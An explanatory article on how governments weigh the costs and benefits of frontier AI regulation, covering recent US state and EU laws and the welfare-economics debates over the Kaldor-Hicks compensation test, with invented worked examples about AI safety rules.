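# Cost-Benefit Analysis of Frontier AI Regulation and the Distribution of Gains and Losses

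## How governments weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst lists a policy's expected effects on people, puts a money value on as many of those effects as possible, and compares the total gain with the total loss. US presidents have required some form of this analysis for federal rules since at least the early 1980s, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and several US states have their own versions. Governments have applied it to some of their recent rules for artificial intelligence but not to others.

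AI rules apply mainly to two kinds of organisation. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Deployers use AI systems on customers, workers or the public, such as a bank that uses one to screen loan applications or an employer that uses one to rank job candidates.

### What the rules require

California's Senate Bill 53, the first US law aimed at frontier developers, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish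 and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find them. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

New York and Illinois have followed with their own laws. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its framework and outside-audit requirements do not apply until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI law as of September 2026,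 according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

Rules for deployers mostly protect people whom an automated system judges. They typically require deployers to tell a person that software helped decide about a job or a loan, explain a refusal, and check the system for discrimination. Colorado enacted a duty of care for both developers and deployers (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists its start date as January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act also covers both groups. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but an amendment postponed those for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," The National Law Review, July 2026).

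Some of these laws require companies to write their own risk assessments, which are easy to confuse with the regulatory impact assessments that governments write. Under SB 53, a developer assesses whether one of its models could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In a regulatory impact assessment, a government evaluates a proposed rule, and it would count the hours that company staff spend on risk assessments as a cost.

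### The steps of a regulatory impact assessment

*Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) laid out the US procedure for agencies that were new to it. Jeffrey Clark was then acting head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal rules. Other governments follow much the same steps, though the details differ.

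An agency starts by identifying the problem, usually a market failure such as an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. For example, a developer that releases a model useful for cyberattacks does not pay for the damage to hospitals that never bought the model. Clark told agencies not to assume that such a failure exists or that one intervention would fix it. If the analyst finds no market failure but still estimates that the rule's benefits exceed its costs, the analysis may have left out a cost.

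The next step is to set the baseline, the predicted state of the world without the rule. Only differences from the baseline count as effects of the rule. This matters a great deal for frontier AI because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, as the California Legislature noted in the findings of SB 53. The law adds little cost for those companies and little protection for the public if they would have continued anyway, and more of both if competition would have eroded the voluntary practice. For Illinois, the baseline includes the California and New York laws, so much of what the state's own law adds is the audit. Clark allowed agencies to present several baselines where the future is unclear, as it nearly always is for AI.

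The agency then compares alternatives, such as stricter and looser versions of the rule. California's legislature considered one of each. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required shutdown mechanisms and third-party audits and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risk. SB 53 kept the disclosure requirements but dropped most of the others. A federal agency choosing between them would have had to estimate the effects of each, as far as feasible.

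The hardest part is putting a dollar value on a rule's effects. Costs include staff time, testing, and the value of products that are delayed or never released. Benefits are mostly avoided harms, which the analyst values by probability. Suppose that a certain cyberattack would do $1 billion of damage and that a rule cuts its yearly chance from 3% to 2%. That reduction is worth $10 million a year. But nobody has good figures for these probabilities, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely severe AI harms are. When the agency cannot put a dollar value on an effect, it describes the effect in words. It lists transfers, which are payments from one group to another, separately from costs and benefits.

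Disclosure rules raise another problem, which Clark addresses in a footnote. Publishing information about safety practices improves safety only if someone acts on it, and that action also costs money. An agency that counts the safety benefits of a transparency rule must therefore also count the cost of the safety work the rule prompts. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that much of SB 53's purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. The value of that evidence is hard to estimate because it depends on laws that nobody has written yet.

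Because costs and benefits arrive in different years, analysts discount them. A sum B that arrives in t years counts today as B / (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. Under Clark's guidance, analysts should report results at both 3% and 7%. The choice of rate can determine whether a rule shows a net benefit. For example, a hypothetical rule might cost $100 million now and prevent $300 million of harm in 20 years. At 3%, the future benefit is worth about $166 million today, for a net gain of $66 million. At 7%, it is worth about $78 million, for a net loss of $22 million. Rules against slow-building or distant AI risks are sensitive to the discount rate because their compliance costs start at once but their benefits come later.

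Net benefits are total discounted benefits minus total discounted costs, regardless of who receives or bears them. Unless a statute requires otherwise, a US agency should choose the alternative with the highest net benefits. The reasoning comes from the compensation test in welfare economics, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, even if no compensation is paid.

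### Why the benefits of AI appear as costs

The terms "cost" and "benefit" often confuse newcomers because the analysis judges the rule, not AI itself. Any good that AI would do counts as a cost to the extent that the rule prevents or delays it, and reducing AI's dangers counts as a benefit. For example, delaying a medical tool by a year is a cost of the rule, and stopping someone from building a bioweapon is a benefit.

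A proper impact assessment of an AI rule counts only the costs and benefits that the rule would cause. The cost of a testing rule therefore excludes most of the future value of AI, because that value would arrive anyway. Its benefit includes only the part of the expected damage from a catastrophe that testing would avert. Both amounts may be small, but public argument about AI regulation tends to compare the total value of AI with the total expected damage.

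When a government repeals a rule the labels swap again: companies' savings become the benefit, and the protection that people lose becomes the cost.

### Who has to write one

In the United States, Executive Order 12866, in force since 1993, requires executive agencies to weigh costs and benefits and to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before publication. The full analysis is required mainly for rules with effects of $100 million or more in a year. Since 2025 the order has also covered independent agencies, which were previously exempt. These include the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, any of which might plausibly write AI rules. Clark expected agencies to do an analysis to inform the public even when a statute leaves them no choice about what to do.

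Congress does not bind itself in this way. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost the Treasury and, above a threshold, what their mandates would cost businesses and states, but it does not weigh those costs against the bills' benefits.

California makes the same distinction between agencies and lawmakers. A state agency must prepare a standardised assessment, which the Department of Finance reviews, when a regulation's economic impact exceeds $50 million in a year, but the legislature does not have to. When members voted on SB 53, they had the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Its section on fiscal effects covers only the state's own spending: about $2 million a year for eight staff at the Department of Justice, $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster, and roughly $1,000 for each hour of courtroom time. It has no estimate of the costs to developers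 or the benefits to the public. New York's legislature also acted without a full assessment, but it gave the Department of Financial Services power to write rules under the RAISE Act, and state agencies there must publish a regulatory impact statement with the rules they propose.

The European Commission assesses the impact of its own major proposals, and an internal panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, reviews the assessments. The European Parliament and the Council, which turn proposals into law, have agreed to assess their own substantial amendments only when they think it appropriate and necessary. For example, negotiators added the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models after the Commission had assessed its 2021 proposal, so that assessment did not cover the chapter. UK departments write impact assessments for significant regulations and most government bills, with scrutiny from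 the independent Regulatory Policy Committee, but Parliament can amend a bill without a new assessment.

*2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025, while Congress passed 68 laws. Most US federal rules therefore come from bodies that must consider costs and benefits. The frontier AI rules, however, have come from state legislatures, which are not required to do so.

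### How much the analysis changes decisions

Most of the evidence comes from the United States and predates 2025, and it suggests that cost-benefit analysis has a modest influence on regulation. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 economically significant federal rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 quantified at least some costs and some benefits. Hahn and Paul Tetlock concluded in 2008 that economic analysis had not had much impact on regulation. Agencies sometimes write the analysis after they have decided on the rule.

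OIRA can send a rule back to an agency, but Susan Dudley, a former head of the office, reported in 2022 that it returned fewer than 1% of rules, while agencies withdrew about 6% during review. These figures probably understate its influence, since staff settle most disputes informally and an agency may soften a draft before OIRA sees it. For a narrow technical standard, a detailed analysis can show that a slightly tighter or looser limit would do better, and OIRA commonly presses for the change. A few pages of general discussion don't give reviewers the evidence to argue for a specific change. A duty to publish a safety framework seems more likely to come with that kind of general discussion than a numerical limit on model behaviour would. OIRA is also limited by its size, roughly 50 people, and by politics, since the White House usually gets the rules it wants.

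Courts have been lenient about the numbers in agencies' cost-benefit analyses. A judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary or capricious", but the rule generally survives if the agency gives reasons for its analytic choices. When fund companies complained in 2013 that a financial regulator had put no figure on the benefit of preventing crises, the federal appeals court in Washington answered that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable." Cass Sunstein, another former head of OIRA, has argued that even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive without a figure for its benefits. Catastrophic AI risk is a close parallel. Most challenges seem to be decided on procedure or legal authority, though nobody has a precise count of how often judges examine the substance of an analysis.

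As of mid-2024, a federal frontier AI rule looked unlikely to fail because of its cost-benefit analysis alone. Much of that judgement rested on practitioners' impressions, and the main stated uncertainty was a possible change of administration. Several things have changed since then.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Dobkin and colleagues report early results in which the government wins about 50% of disputes over statutory meaning, down from about 70% before. Because these disputes concern an agency's legal powers, an AI rule based on an old statute is now more vulnerable in court, even if its economic case is strong.

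President Trump kept Executive Order 12866 but added a cap on regulatory costs and a requirement to remove ten rules for each new one. According to *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones that year and saved $211.8 billion in regulatory costs. That figure does not subtract the benefits that the old rules provided. In October 2025 Clark encouraged agencies to justify repeals by legal argument instead of impact analysis, and promised to review repeals of "facially unlawful" rules within 14 days. Dudley objected that this would reduce analytical rigour. A new federal AI rule now faces a cost cap on top of the usual analysis, while a repeal may need hardly any analysis.

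### Whom an AI rule touches

Net benefits combine many people's gains and losses into a single total. The groups below overlap. For example, a software engineer may own shares in an AI developer, use its model at work and fear losing their job to it. A rule can also both help and hurt the same group.

- Owners and staff of frontier developers. They bear compliance costs and delays first. They may gain if the rule burdens rivals more, or if it prevents an accident that would discredit the whole industry.
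- Businesses that use the models, including deployers. They may pay more or wait longer, and they get better information about what they are buying.
- Consumers, who can lose cheap or early access to useful products. A patient who would have benefited from a delayed tool may never learn of the loss.
- Workers. Some would earn more with AI and some would lose their jobs to it, so a rule that slows adoption helps one set and harms the other. Bommasani and colleagues left effects on labour out of their report to California's governor.
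- Small firms. Fixed compliance costs weigh more on them, which is one reason SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. They can still feel the law through the prices of the models they build on.
- People exposed to harm, such as the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or applicants whom a faulty system rejects. Many of them never chose to use AI.
- Foreigners. They use American models and would suffer from a catastrophe that began in California, yet Clark described the aim of US review as net benefits "to the American people".
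- Future people, who would inherit both the gains from faster progress and the damage from a disaster. They buy nothing today, so no market records what they would pay to avoid it.

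## The compensation test

The compensation test grew out of an argument about what economists may say as economists. They could call a change an improvement without making a moral judgement only if someone gained and no one lost, which is known as a Pareto improvement after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Almost no policy meets this standard because, as Hicks (1939) explained in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, any ordinary change in economic policy moves prices, and a price change that helps one side of a market hurts the other. A rule that delays AI models hurts the people waiting to sell or use them, and repealing it would hurt the people it protected.

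Earlier economists, including Arthur Pigou of Cambridge, had dealt with this by adding up welfare directly. They argued that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so taxing the rich to give to the poor raises the total. Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics attacked that reasoning in the 1930s. As Murray Rothbard recounts in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Robbins showed that it compares one person's satisfaction with another's, and that such comparisons involve ethical judgements. An economist can observe that Ann chooses tea over coffee, but not whether she enjoys her tea more than Bob enjoys his.

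Taken strictly, Robbins's objection left economists with almost nothing to say about policy. Roy Harrod illustrated the problem in 1938 with Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and cut landlords' rents. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Welfare Economics*, Harrod argued that economists could conclude the community gained more than the landlords lost only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense, an assumption Robbins thought unwarranted.

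### Kaldor's answer and Hicks's

Nicholas Kaldor, also at the London School of Economics, replied in September 1939. He argued that free trade in grain raised the country's total income, so the government could have compensated the landlords in full and still left everyone else better off. In a passage that Glick and Lozada (2021) quote in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, he wrote that in all such cases "it is possible to make everybody better off than before". For Kaldor, showing this was enough to make the economist's case. Whether the landlords should actually get the money was a political question on which economists could offer no professional opinion.

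Hicks took up the idea three months later. He compared the economist's problem to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that all work on different principles. The investigator could throw them out and use their own thermometer, which Hicks called the way of the prophet and the social reformer, or could average the readings. But an average needs weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set, even equal weights. Kaldor's method attracted him because it seemed to need no weights.

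Hicks first calls an economy optimal if no "permitted reorganisation" would make anyone better off, where a reorganisation is permitted only if it harms nobody. He then concedes that no simple reform meets this condition, and widens the definition to include any reorganisation that "will allow of compensation being paid" and still show a net advantage, so compensation only has to be possible. He measures the loss from a firm's closure as the compensation its customers would need for doing without the product, plus the compensation its owners and workers would need for earning less elsewhere. Analysts today make essentially the same calculation when they estimate the cost of a delayed product.

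Kaldor left payment to politicians, and Hicks denied that compensation ought always to be given. Their texts therefore don't support the argument in Cayford's (2023) *The Costly Betrayal of Cost-Benefit's Promise* that both men required payment and that later economists quietly dropped the condition. But Cayford is right that Hicks cared about compensation. Hicks complained that past reforms had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name." He wanted economists to consider every reform together with some way of compensating the losers, to count any production lost through the compensation, and to reject reforms whose gains were too small to cover it. That is stricter than the procedure most agencies follow now. Pareto was stricter still. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) found that in 1894 he wanted compensation to count in policy only if it was carried out.

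In a footnote, Hicks mentions the "hard-boiled" view that losers deserve no compensation because they should have allowed for the risk. He calls it probably decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. On that view, a translator who loses work to a language model is owed nothing. The view is much weaker if the change came faster than a sensible translator could have planned for.

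### Two versions of the test

Under Kaldor's version, a change passes if the winners could pay the losers enough to accept it and still gain. Under the version that textbooks credit to Hicks, a change passes if the losers could not afford to pay the winners enough to give it up. Hicks's 1939 paper contains only Kaldor's version, and the other comes from his later work. The two versions differ in who makes the hypothetical payment and in which situation the bargaining starts from.

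Each version has its own measure of gains and losses in money. Kaldor's uses the compensating variation (CV), the sum of money that would leave a person as well off after a change as before it. For a winner, this is the most they would pay for the change. For a loser it is the least they would accept to put up with it, with a minus sign in front. The change passes if

CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ > 0,

with one term for each person affected.

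The Hicks version uses the equivalent variation (EV), the sum of money that would affect a person as much as the change if they gained or lost it instead. For a winner, it is the least they would accept to go without the change, and for a loser, it is minus the most they would pay to stop it. The change passes if the EVs add up to more than zero. Feldman notes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that the compensating and equivalent variations are usually close for a single person. They can still differ enough for the two versions to disagree, and in some cases a change and its reversal both pass the same test.

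Cost-benefit analysis in practice follows the Kaldor form, and the sum of everyone's compensating variations is what official guidance calls net benefits.

### A waiting period for new models

Suppose a government requires developers to wait 90 days between finishing a new frontier model and releasing it. During that time, outside testers look for dangerous capabilities, and banks and software companies prepare for the new kinds of fraud and hacking that the model makes possible. The figures below are invented to show the method. Each person belongs to only one group, and the gains and losses are yearly totals of compensating variations.

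| Group | People | Average income | Total gain or loss | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and staff of frontier developers | 1 million | $400,000 | −$6 billion | −$6,000 |
| Business and professional users | 50 million | $100,000 | −$4 billion | −$80 |
| Workers at risk of displacement | 10 million | $40,000 | +$3 billion | +$300 |
| People exposed to AI-enabled fraud and attacks | 100 million | $30,000 | +$5 billion | +$50 |
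| **Total** | **161 million** | | **−$2 billion** | |

Under the rule, developers lose sales, and their customers wait longer for better tools. Workers whom the next model might replace keep their current wages a little longer, and fewer people lose money to scams. The people who gain would pay at most $8 billion a year for the rule, but the people who lose would need at least $10 billion a year to accept it. The winners couldn't fully compensate the losers and still be better off, so the rule fails the compensation test by $2 billion a year.

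The rule would easily win a vote if people voted by their own gain, since 110 million people gain and 51 million lose. These counts don't affect the result of the compensation test, and income affects it only by influencing what people would pay or accept.

### From "could compensate" to "is better"

The case for treating the total as a verdict runs as follows:

1. People are the best judges of their own welfare, so a change makes someone better off if they prefer it.
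2. A change that makes someone better off and no one worse off is an improvement.
3. If the compensating variations add up to more than zero, the winners could compensate the losers in full and still gain.
4. So the change, together with the payments, would be an improvement.
5. Whether anyone makes the payments is a separate question about distribution, which belongs to politicians.
6. So the change is an improvement, whether or not anyone makes the payments.

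Few people reject the Pareto principle. The premise that people can judge their own welfare is a reasonable default, but it is shaky for AI. For example, someone who has never heard of voice cloning can't sensibly say what protection from it is worth.

The claim that the winners could pay needs two qualifications. Large payments can shift prices, so a positive total does not strictly guarantee that full compensation is possible. Collecting and paying out money also uses some of it up. Suppose the waiting period is already law, a new government wants to repeal it, and every figure in the table changes sign (which need not happen, because what people would pay for something can differ from what they would accept to lose it). Developers and users now gain $10 billion and the other two groups lose $8 billion, so repeal passes by $2 billion. But if collecting and paying out $8 billion wastes more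 than 25 cents on the dollar, the whole surplus disappears. Hicks would have counted that waste if compensation was intended, but the standard test ignores it.

Anthony de Jasay raises a different doubt in Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* He argues that if the winners could pay the losers and still gain, they could make the deal themselves, so anyone who wants the state to intervene should explain what blocks a private deal but does not also block the state. For the waiting period, the explanation is that a hundred million people with $50 each at stake can't negotiate with a handful of developers.

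The main problem is in the last step. Premise 4 is about the change combined with the payments, but the conclusion is about the change alone. In the repeal example, the developers and their users could give each worker $300 and each exposed person $50 and still have $2 billion left. The repeal passes the test even if they give nothing, and the workers and exposed people are then as badly off as if the winners had been unable to pay.

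Amartya Sen posed a dilemma for the compensation test. If the winners do pay, the result is a Pareto improvement, and nobody needs the test to recognise it. If they don't pay, it is hard to see why the losers, or anyone else, should care that the winners could have paid. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman, quoted by Glick and Lozada, similarly argued that there is no reason to expect people to agree to a harmful policy "in virtue of its potential to be something other than it is."

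In *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), Ian Little objected that words like "wealth" and "efficiency" are terms of praise. An economist who says that a repeal raises national wealth has in effect recommended it, including its effects on the distribution of income, while claiming to have no view on distribution. Little wanted economists to state their views on distribution openly and weigh them alongside the compensation test.

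In Cayford's example, Janet would rather have a dollar than her slice of pie, and Albert would rather have the pie than a dollar. If Albert buys it, both gain. If someone takes the pie from Janet and gives it to Albert without paying her, the dollar figures are the same, but nobody can tell from them whether the two are better off overall. The pie may be Janet's only food today, while Albert is well fed and barely wants it. To call the transfer an improvement, an economist has to assume that a dollar means as much to Albert as to Janet. Robbins had ruled out this kind of comparison, and Kaldor had set out to avoid it.

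This seems decisive against the test as a definition of "better", but it leaves room for a narrower use. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, treats Kaldor's test as a test of economic efficiency. On this reading, a positive total shows that there is a surplus, which is useful to know, but a government still has to judge who gets it. US practice goes further, since Clark's guidance normally bases the decision on the total, and justifying that takes a better argument than the one above.

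### The averaging defence

The best argument available is that the losers from one decision are the winners from the next. Harold Hotelling used it in 1938, when he proposed that railways and utilities charge only what an extra unit costs to supply and that taxes cover the rest. Some people would lose from any single project, but a large programme would spread the benefits widely enough for most people in every part of the country to come out ahead. Hicks adopted the idea in 1941. He thought that if a community made every change that passed the test and no others, almost everyone would very probably be better off after enough time. *Probabilistic Compensation Criteria* (Polinsky, 1972) put this multiple-change approach into a general probabilistic framework.

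If gains and losses average out over the years, gains from other decisions compensate people for what they lose from any one decision. This would answer the objection that compensation goes unpaid.

A person's gains and losses can take many rules to even out. Suppose each rule that passes the test gives a person an average gain of $10, with a standard deviation of $100. After n independent rules, the expected total gain is 10n dollars and its standard deviation is 100√n dollars. If outcomes roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the person has lost overall is 46% after one rule, 41% after five, 16% after 100 and about 2% after 400.

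Whether the outcomes are independent matters as much as the number of rules. A person's job or town may tend to put them on the same side each time. If this creates a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes of any two rules, their chance of an overall loss never falls below about 38%, however many rules the government adopts. For someone in a group that loses on average, each extra rule adds to the expected loss.

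So the defence holds only if there are many decisions, each small for the people affected and largely independent of the others, and no group loses regularly. It also requires governments to apply the test consistently, because Hicks's claim was about a community that does so.

A few large AI rules do badly on all of these. The US has five or fewer frontier AI laws so far. Their effects are also correlated, because most AI rules affect the same people in the same direction. Each rule that speeds up releases benefits a developer's shareholders and adds pressure on the same clerks, translators and call-centre staff. Trade policy offers a warning. Glick and Lozada (2025) argue that free trade did significant and often lasting harm to workers while its defenders pointed to the net gain. They are openly hostile to the compensation test, but they describe a plausible mechanism, which is that a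 person who loses a factory job doesn't usually own shares in the companies that gained.

A defender could answer that AI rules are a small part of what governments do, so a worker who loses from an AI rule may gain from rules on air quality or road safety. This is a fair reply if the losses are small, and it might justify the test for the exposed people who each lose $50 in the repeal example. It works less well for the workers, because their average loss of $300 could consist of 200,000 people who each lose $15,000 and 9.8 million who lose nothing. Someone who lost $15,000 would need 300 other rules worth $50 each to break even, and no number of later rules could compensate a person killed in an AI-assisted attack.

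Governments also do not apply the test consistently. The averaging in Hicks's argument depends on a series of decisions that have passed the test, but the state legislatures that wrote the frontier AI laws did not have to use it.

Some economists defend the test on the grounds that people who didn't know whether they would win or lose might agree in advance to a rule of maximising net benefits, because it gives them the best average prospect. Glick and Lozada reject this, partly because what people would pay depends on what they own, so the test tends to favour those who already have more. Someone who might turn out to be poor has a reason to refuse such a rule. People also know a good deal about their position by the time an AI rule comes up. A developer's shareholder and a call-centre worker can both guess whether they will gain or lose from a waiting period.

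The averaging defence holds for some AI rules. A standard format for incident reports or a small change to a testing protocol costs each company little, and there will be many such decisions with no obvious regular loser. For these, an agency can reasonably add up the costs and benefits and decide by the net total. For a 90-day waiting period, or its repeal, the agency should also be able to say who loses, how much, and whether anything else is likely to make up for the loss.

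## Why the answer depends on the starting point

The compensation test compares a change with the situation before it, so a government considering a new rule starts from a world without the rule, while a government considering its repeal starts from a world with it. If adopting the rule is an improvement, repealing it shouldn't also count as one. But in 1941, two years after Kaldor and Hicks proposed the test, the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that adopting a rule and repealing it can both pass.

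### A rule and its repeal can both pass

Suppose an economy has two people, Ann and Ben, and two goods that they can trade, AI services and security services. Each person's welfare is the square root of their AI services plus the square root of their security services. A second unit of a good therefore adds less than the first, and both people would rather have one unit of each good than two units of either. A safety rule moves engineers from building AI products to protecting people against misuse, so the economy produces more security services and fewer AI services.

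| Situation | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 2 AI | 1 security | 1.41 | 1 |
| With the rule | 1 AI | 2 security | 1 | 1.41 |
| With the rule, if Ben paid Ann | 1 AI, 1 security | 1 security | 2 | 1 |
| Without the rule, if Ann paid Ben | 1 AI | 1 AI, 1 security | 1 | 2 |

The rule lowers Ann from √2, or 1.41, to 1 and raises Ben from 1 to 1.41. It passes because Ben could give Ann one unit of security and both would be at least as well off as before the rule. Ann would have √1 + √1 = 2, up from 1.41, and Ben would be back at 1.

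Now the rule is in force and a new government proposes to repeal it. Ann would gain and Ben would lose. Ann could give Ben one unit of AI, which would raise him to 2, above the 1.41 he has under the rule, and leave her at 1, where she already is. So the repeal also passes the test. A legislature that followed the test strictly would adopt the rule, repeal it and adopt it again, and if the winner never compensated the loser, each change would leave one of them worse off.

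Feldman reports that Scitovsky called this an "absurd result" and proposed a double test, under which a change counts as an improvement only if it passes and its reversal fails. The double test rejects both the rule and its repeal, so Ann and Ben stay in whichever situation they are already in. Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that even the double test depends on how the goods are divided at the moment of comparison. He wanted economists to compare every division that each situation makes possible, and to call one situation better only if it offers more whatever the division. By that standard the rule is neither better nor worse, and in this example it affects only which of them comes out ahead. With or without the rule, the best combinations of Ann's welfare a and Ben's welfare b that they can reach by trading and sharing satisfy a² + b² = (1 + √2)².

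In *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) discuss an example with the same quantities that Jules Coleman used in 1980 to argue against relying on cost-benefit analysis. They point out that the two people in the example have missed an obvious trade. Without the rule, Ann could swap one unit of AI for half a unit of security, and both would rise to 1.71. Once Ann and Ben have made every trade worth making, neither the rule nor the repeal passes.

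This reply is stronger against the example than against Scitovsky's argument. Feldman notes that both positions in Scitovsky's own case were already efficient, meaning nobody could gain from further trade without someone else losing. The reply also assumes that people can reach an efficient position by trading, but the usual reason for an AI rule is that they can't. Just and colleagues accept that the problem remains relevant where a market failure can't be corrected.

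They also prove that when everyone pays and accepts payment in the same good, a reversal requires at least one person who would pay more to get the change than they would accept to go without it. Ordinary goods do not produce that pattern. But for Ann and Ben, the result then depends on which good is used. If all payments are in security, Ben would pay up to 1 unit for the rule and Ann would accept 0.17, so the rule passes, while the repeal fails because Ann would have no security to offer. If all payments are in AI, the repeal passes and the rule fails.

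### A surplus that nobody can pay out

Agencies add up money sums called compensating variations and treat a positive total as proof that the winners could compensate the losers, without working out who could transfer which goods to whom. In 1974 the economist Robin Boadway showed that the total can be positive even when such compensation is impossible.

Suppose Dan has no use for AI and spends all his money on security, while Cara always splits her budget evenly between the two. There are 100 units of each good, and security costs $1 a unit. Cara has all the AI and 40 units of security, and Dan has the other 60. If AI costs 40 cents a unit, Cara's AI and security are each worth $40. Her $80 budget is already split evenly, so she doesn't want to trade.

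The government now makes Dan hand 50 units of security to Cara. Nobody produces anything new. Cara has 90 units of security and still splits her spending evenly, so the price of AI must rise to 90 cents, which gives her a budget of $180. The price of AI is now 2.25 times what it was, and because AI takes half of her spending, her cost of living has risen by a factor of the square root of 2.25, or 1.5. She would need $120 to be as well off as before, so her compensating variation is $60. Dan's is −$50, and the total is +$10.

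Cara could not pay Dan his $50 and keep $10. If she gave back the 50 units of security, she would have what she started with. The extra $10 depends on her selling some AI at 90 cents, and she would find no buyer.

Reversing the transfer also shows a $10 surplus. When Cara gives the 50 units back, Dan gains $50. Cara's budget falls to $80, and at the old 40-cent price she would need $120 to be as well off as she was before giving them back, so she loses $40.

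The paradox isn't specific to these numbers. Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, showed that when an economy moves from one efficient position to another, this sum is never negative and is usually positive. They concluded that if the government can move money between people without waste, a positive sum is necessary but not sufficient for compensation to be possible. The sum is therefore more reliable for rejecting a change than for approving one. In the earlier example of a 90-day waiting period for new models, the rule's total of −$2 billion a year shows that its winners couldn't compensate its losers. The repeal's total of +$2 billion doesn't show whether the developers and their users could have compensated the people who lost from the repeal.

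Johansson and Kriström (2022), in *The Boadway Paradox Revisited*, propose fixing this by valuing gains and losses in an economy where everyone stays at their original level of welfare. Under that method a pure redistribution adds up to zero, as it should. In Cara and Dan's case, the price of AI would stay at 40 cents, and Cara's $50 gain would cancel Dan's loss. The method is hard to apply because an agency would have to estimate prices for an economy in which the compensation takes place, which it normally does not.

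### Approving one step at a time

Scitovsky's double test rules out approving a change and then its immediate reversal, but it does not rule out longer loops. Gorman proved in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* (1955) that the test is not transitive, meaning that B can be better than A under the test, and C better than B, without C being better than A. A government that applies the test at every step can therefore approve a series of changes that leads back to where it started.

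In the invented example below, the scores rank situations for each person separately, and only one scheme of payments is available under each regime.

| Regime | Ann and Ben with no payments | Ann and Ben after payments |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety frameworks | 5 and 5 | 3 and 9 |
| Disclosure law | 9 and 1 | 6 and 6 |
| Disclosure law with outside audits | 2 and 8 | 10 and 2 |

Under voluntary frameworks, both people score 5. A disclosure law with payments would give both of them 6. Without payments, it gives Ann 9 and the other person 1, and no arrangement under voluntary frameworks would improve on Ann's 9. The law therefore passes the double test. Adding audits also passes, because audits with payments would give 10 and 2, which is better for both people than 9 and 1, and the disclosure law offers nothing better for both than the 2 and 8 they get with audits. But abolishing the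 law and the audits passes too, because voluntary frameworks with payments would give 3 and 9, which is better for both than 2 and 8. The double test gives a clear answer at each step, but the three steps lead back to voluntary frameworks.

A series of changes can also leave everyone worse off even if each one passes the compensation test. Lozada's rough draft *The Uselessness of Cost-Benefit/Kaldor-Hicks Evaluations in a General Framework* (2021) quotes an example with three such changes by the legal scholar Bruce Chapman. Lozada argues that a single change can have the same result. A change that raises the output of one good and lowers the output of none passes Kaldor's test in its original form even when the new division of goods harms every person, because some other division would have helped them all.

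Governments have written frontier AI rules in steps. An assessment of the Illinois audits takes California's disclosure law as given, and an assessment of the next state's law will take both as given. Each rule could pass its cost-benefit test while the whole set fails when compared with having none of the rules, or each could fail while the set passes. Assessing only the latest rule can't reveal this, so an agency that adds to existing rules has a reason to occasionally compare the whole set with having none.

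### Small rules and large ones

All of these puzzles involve changes in relative prices. Feldman explains that when relative prices stay the same, every good can stand in for money, and adding up gains and losses across people creates no contradictions. The sums are also consistent if people never switch between goods as prices change, or if everyone has the same tastes and splits a large budget in the same proportions as a small one. Few real populations meet those last two conditions. Constant relative prices are the standard assumption in cost-benefit studies, and it is a good one for a small project such as a footbridge, which does not change the price of steel.

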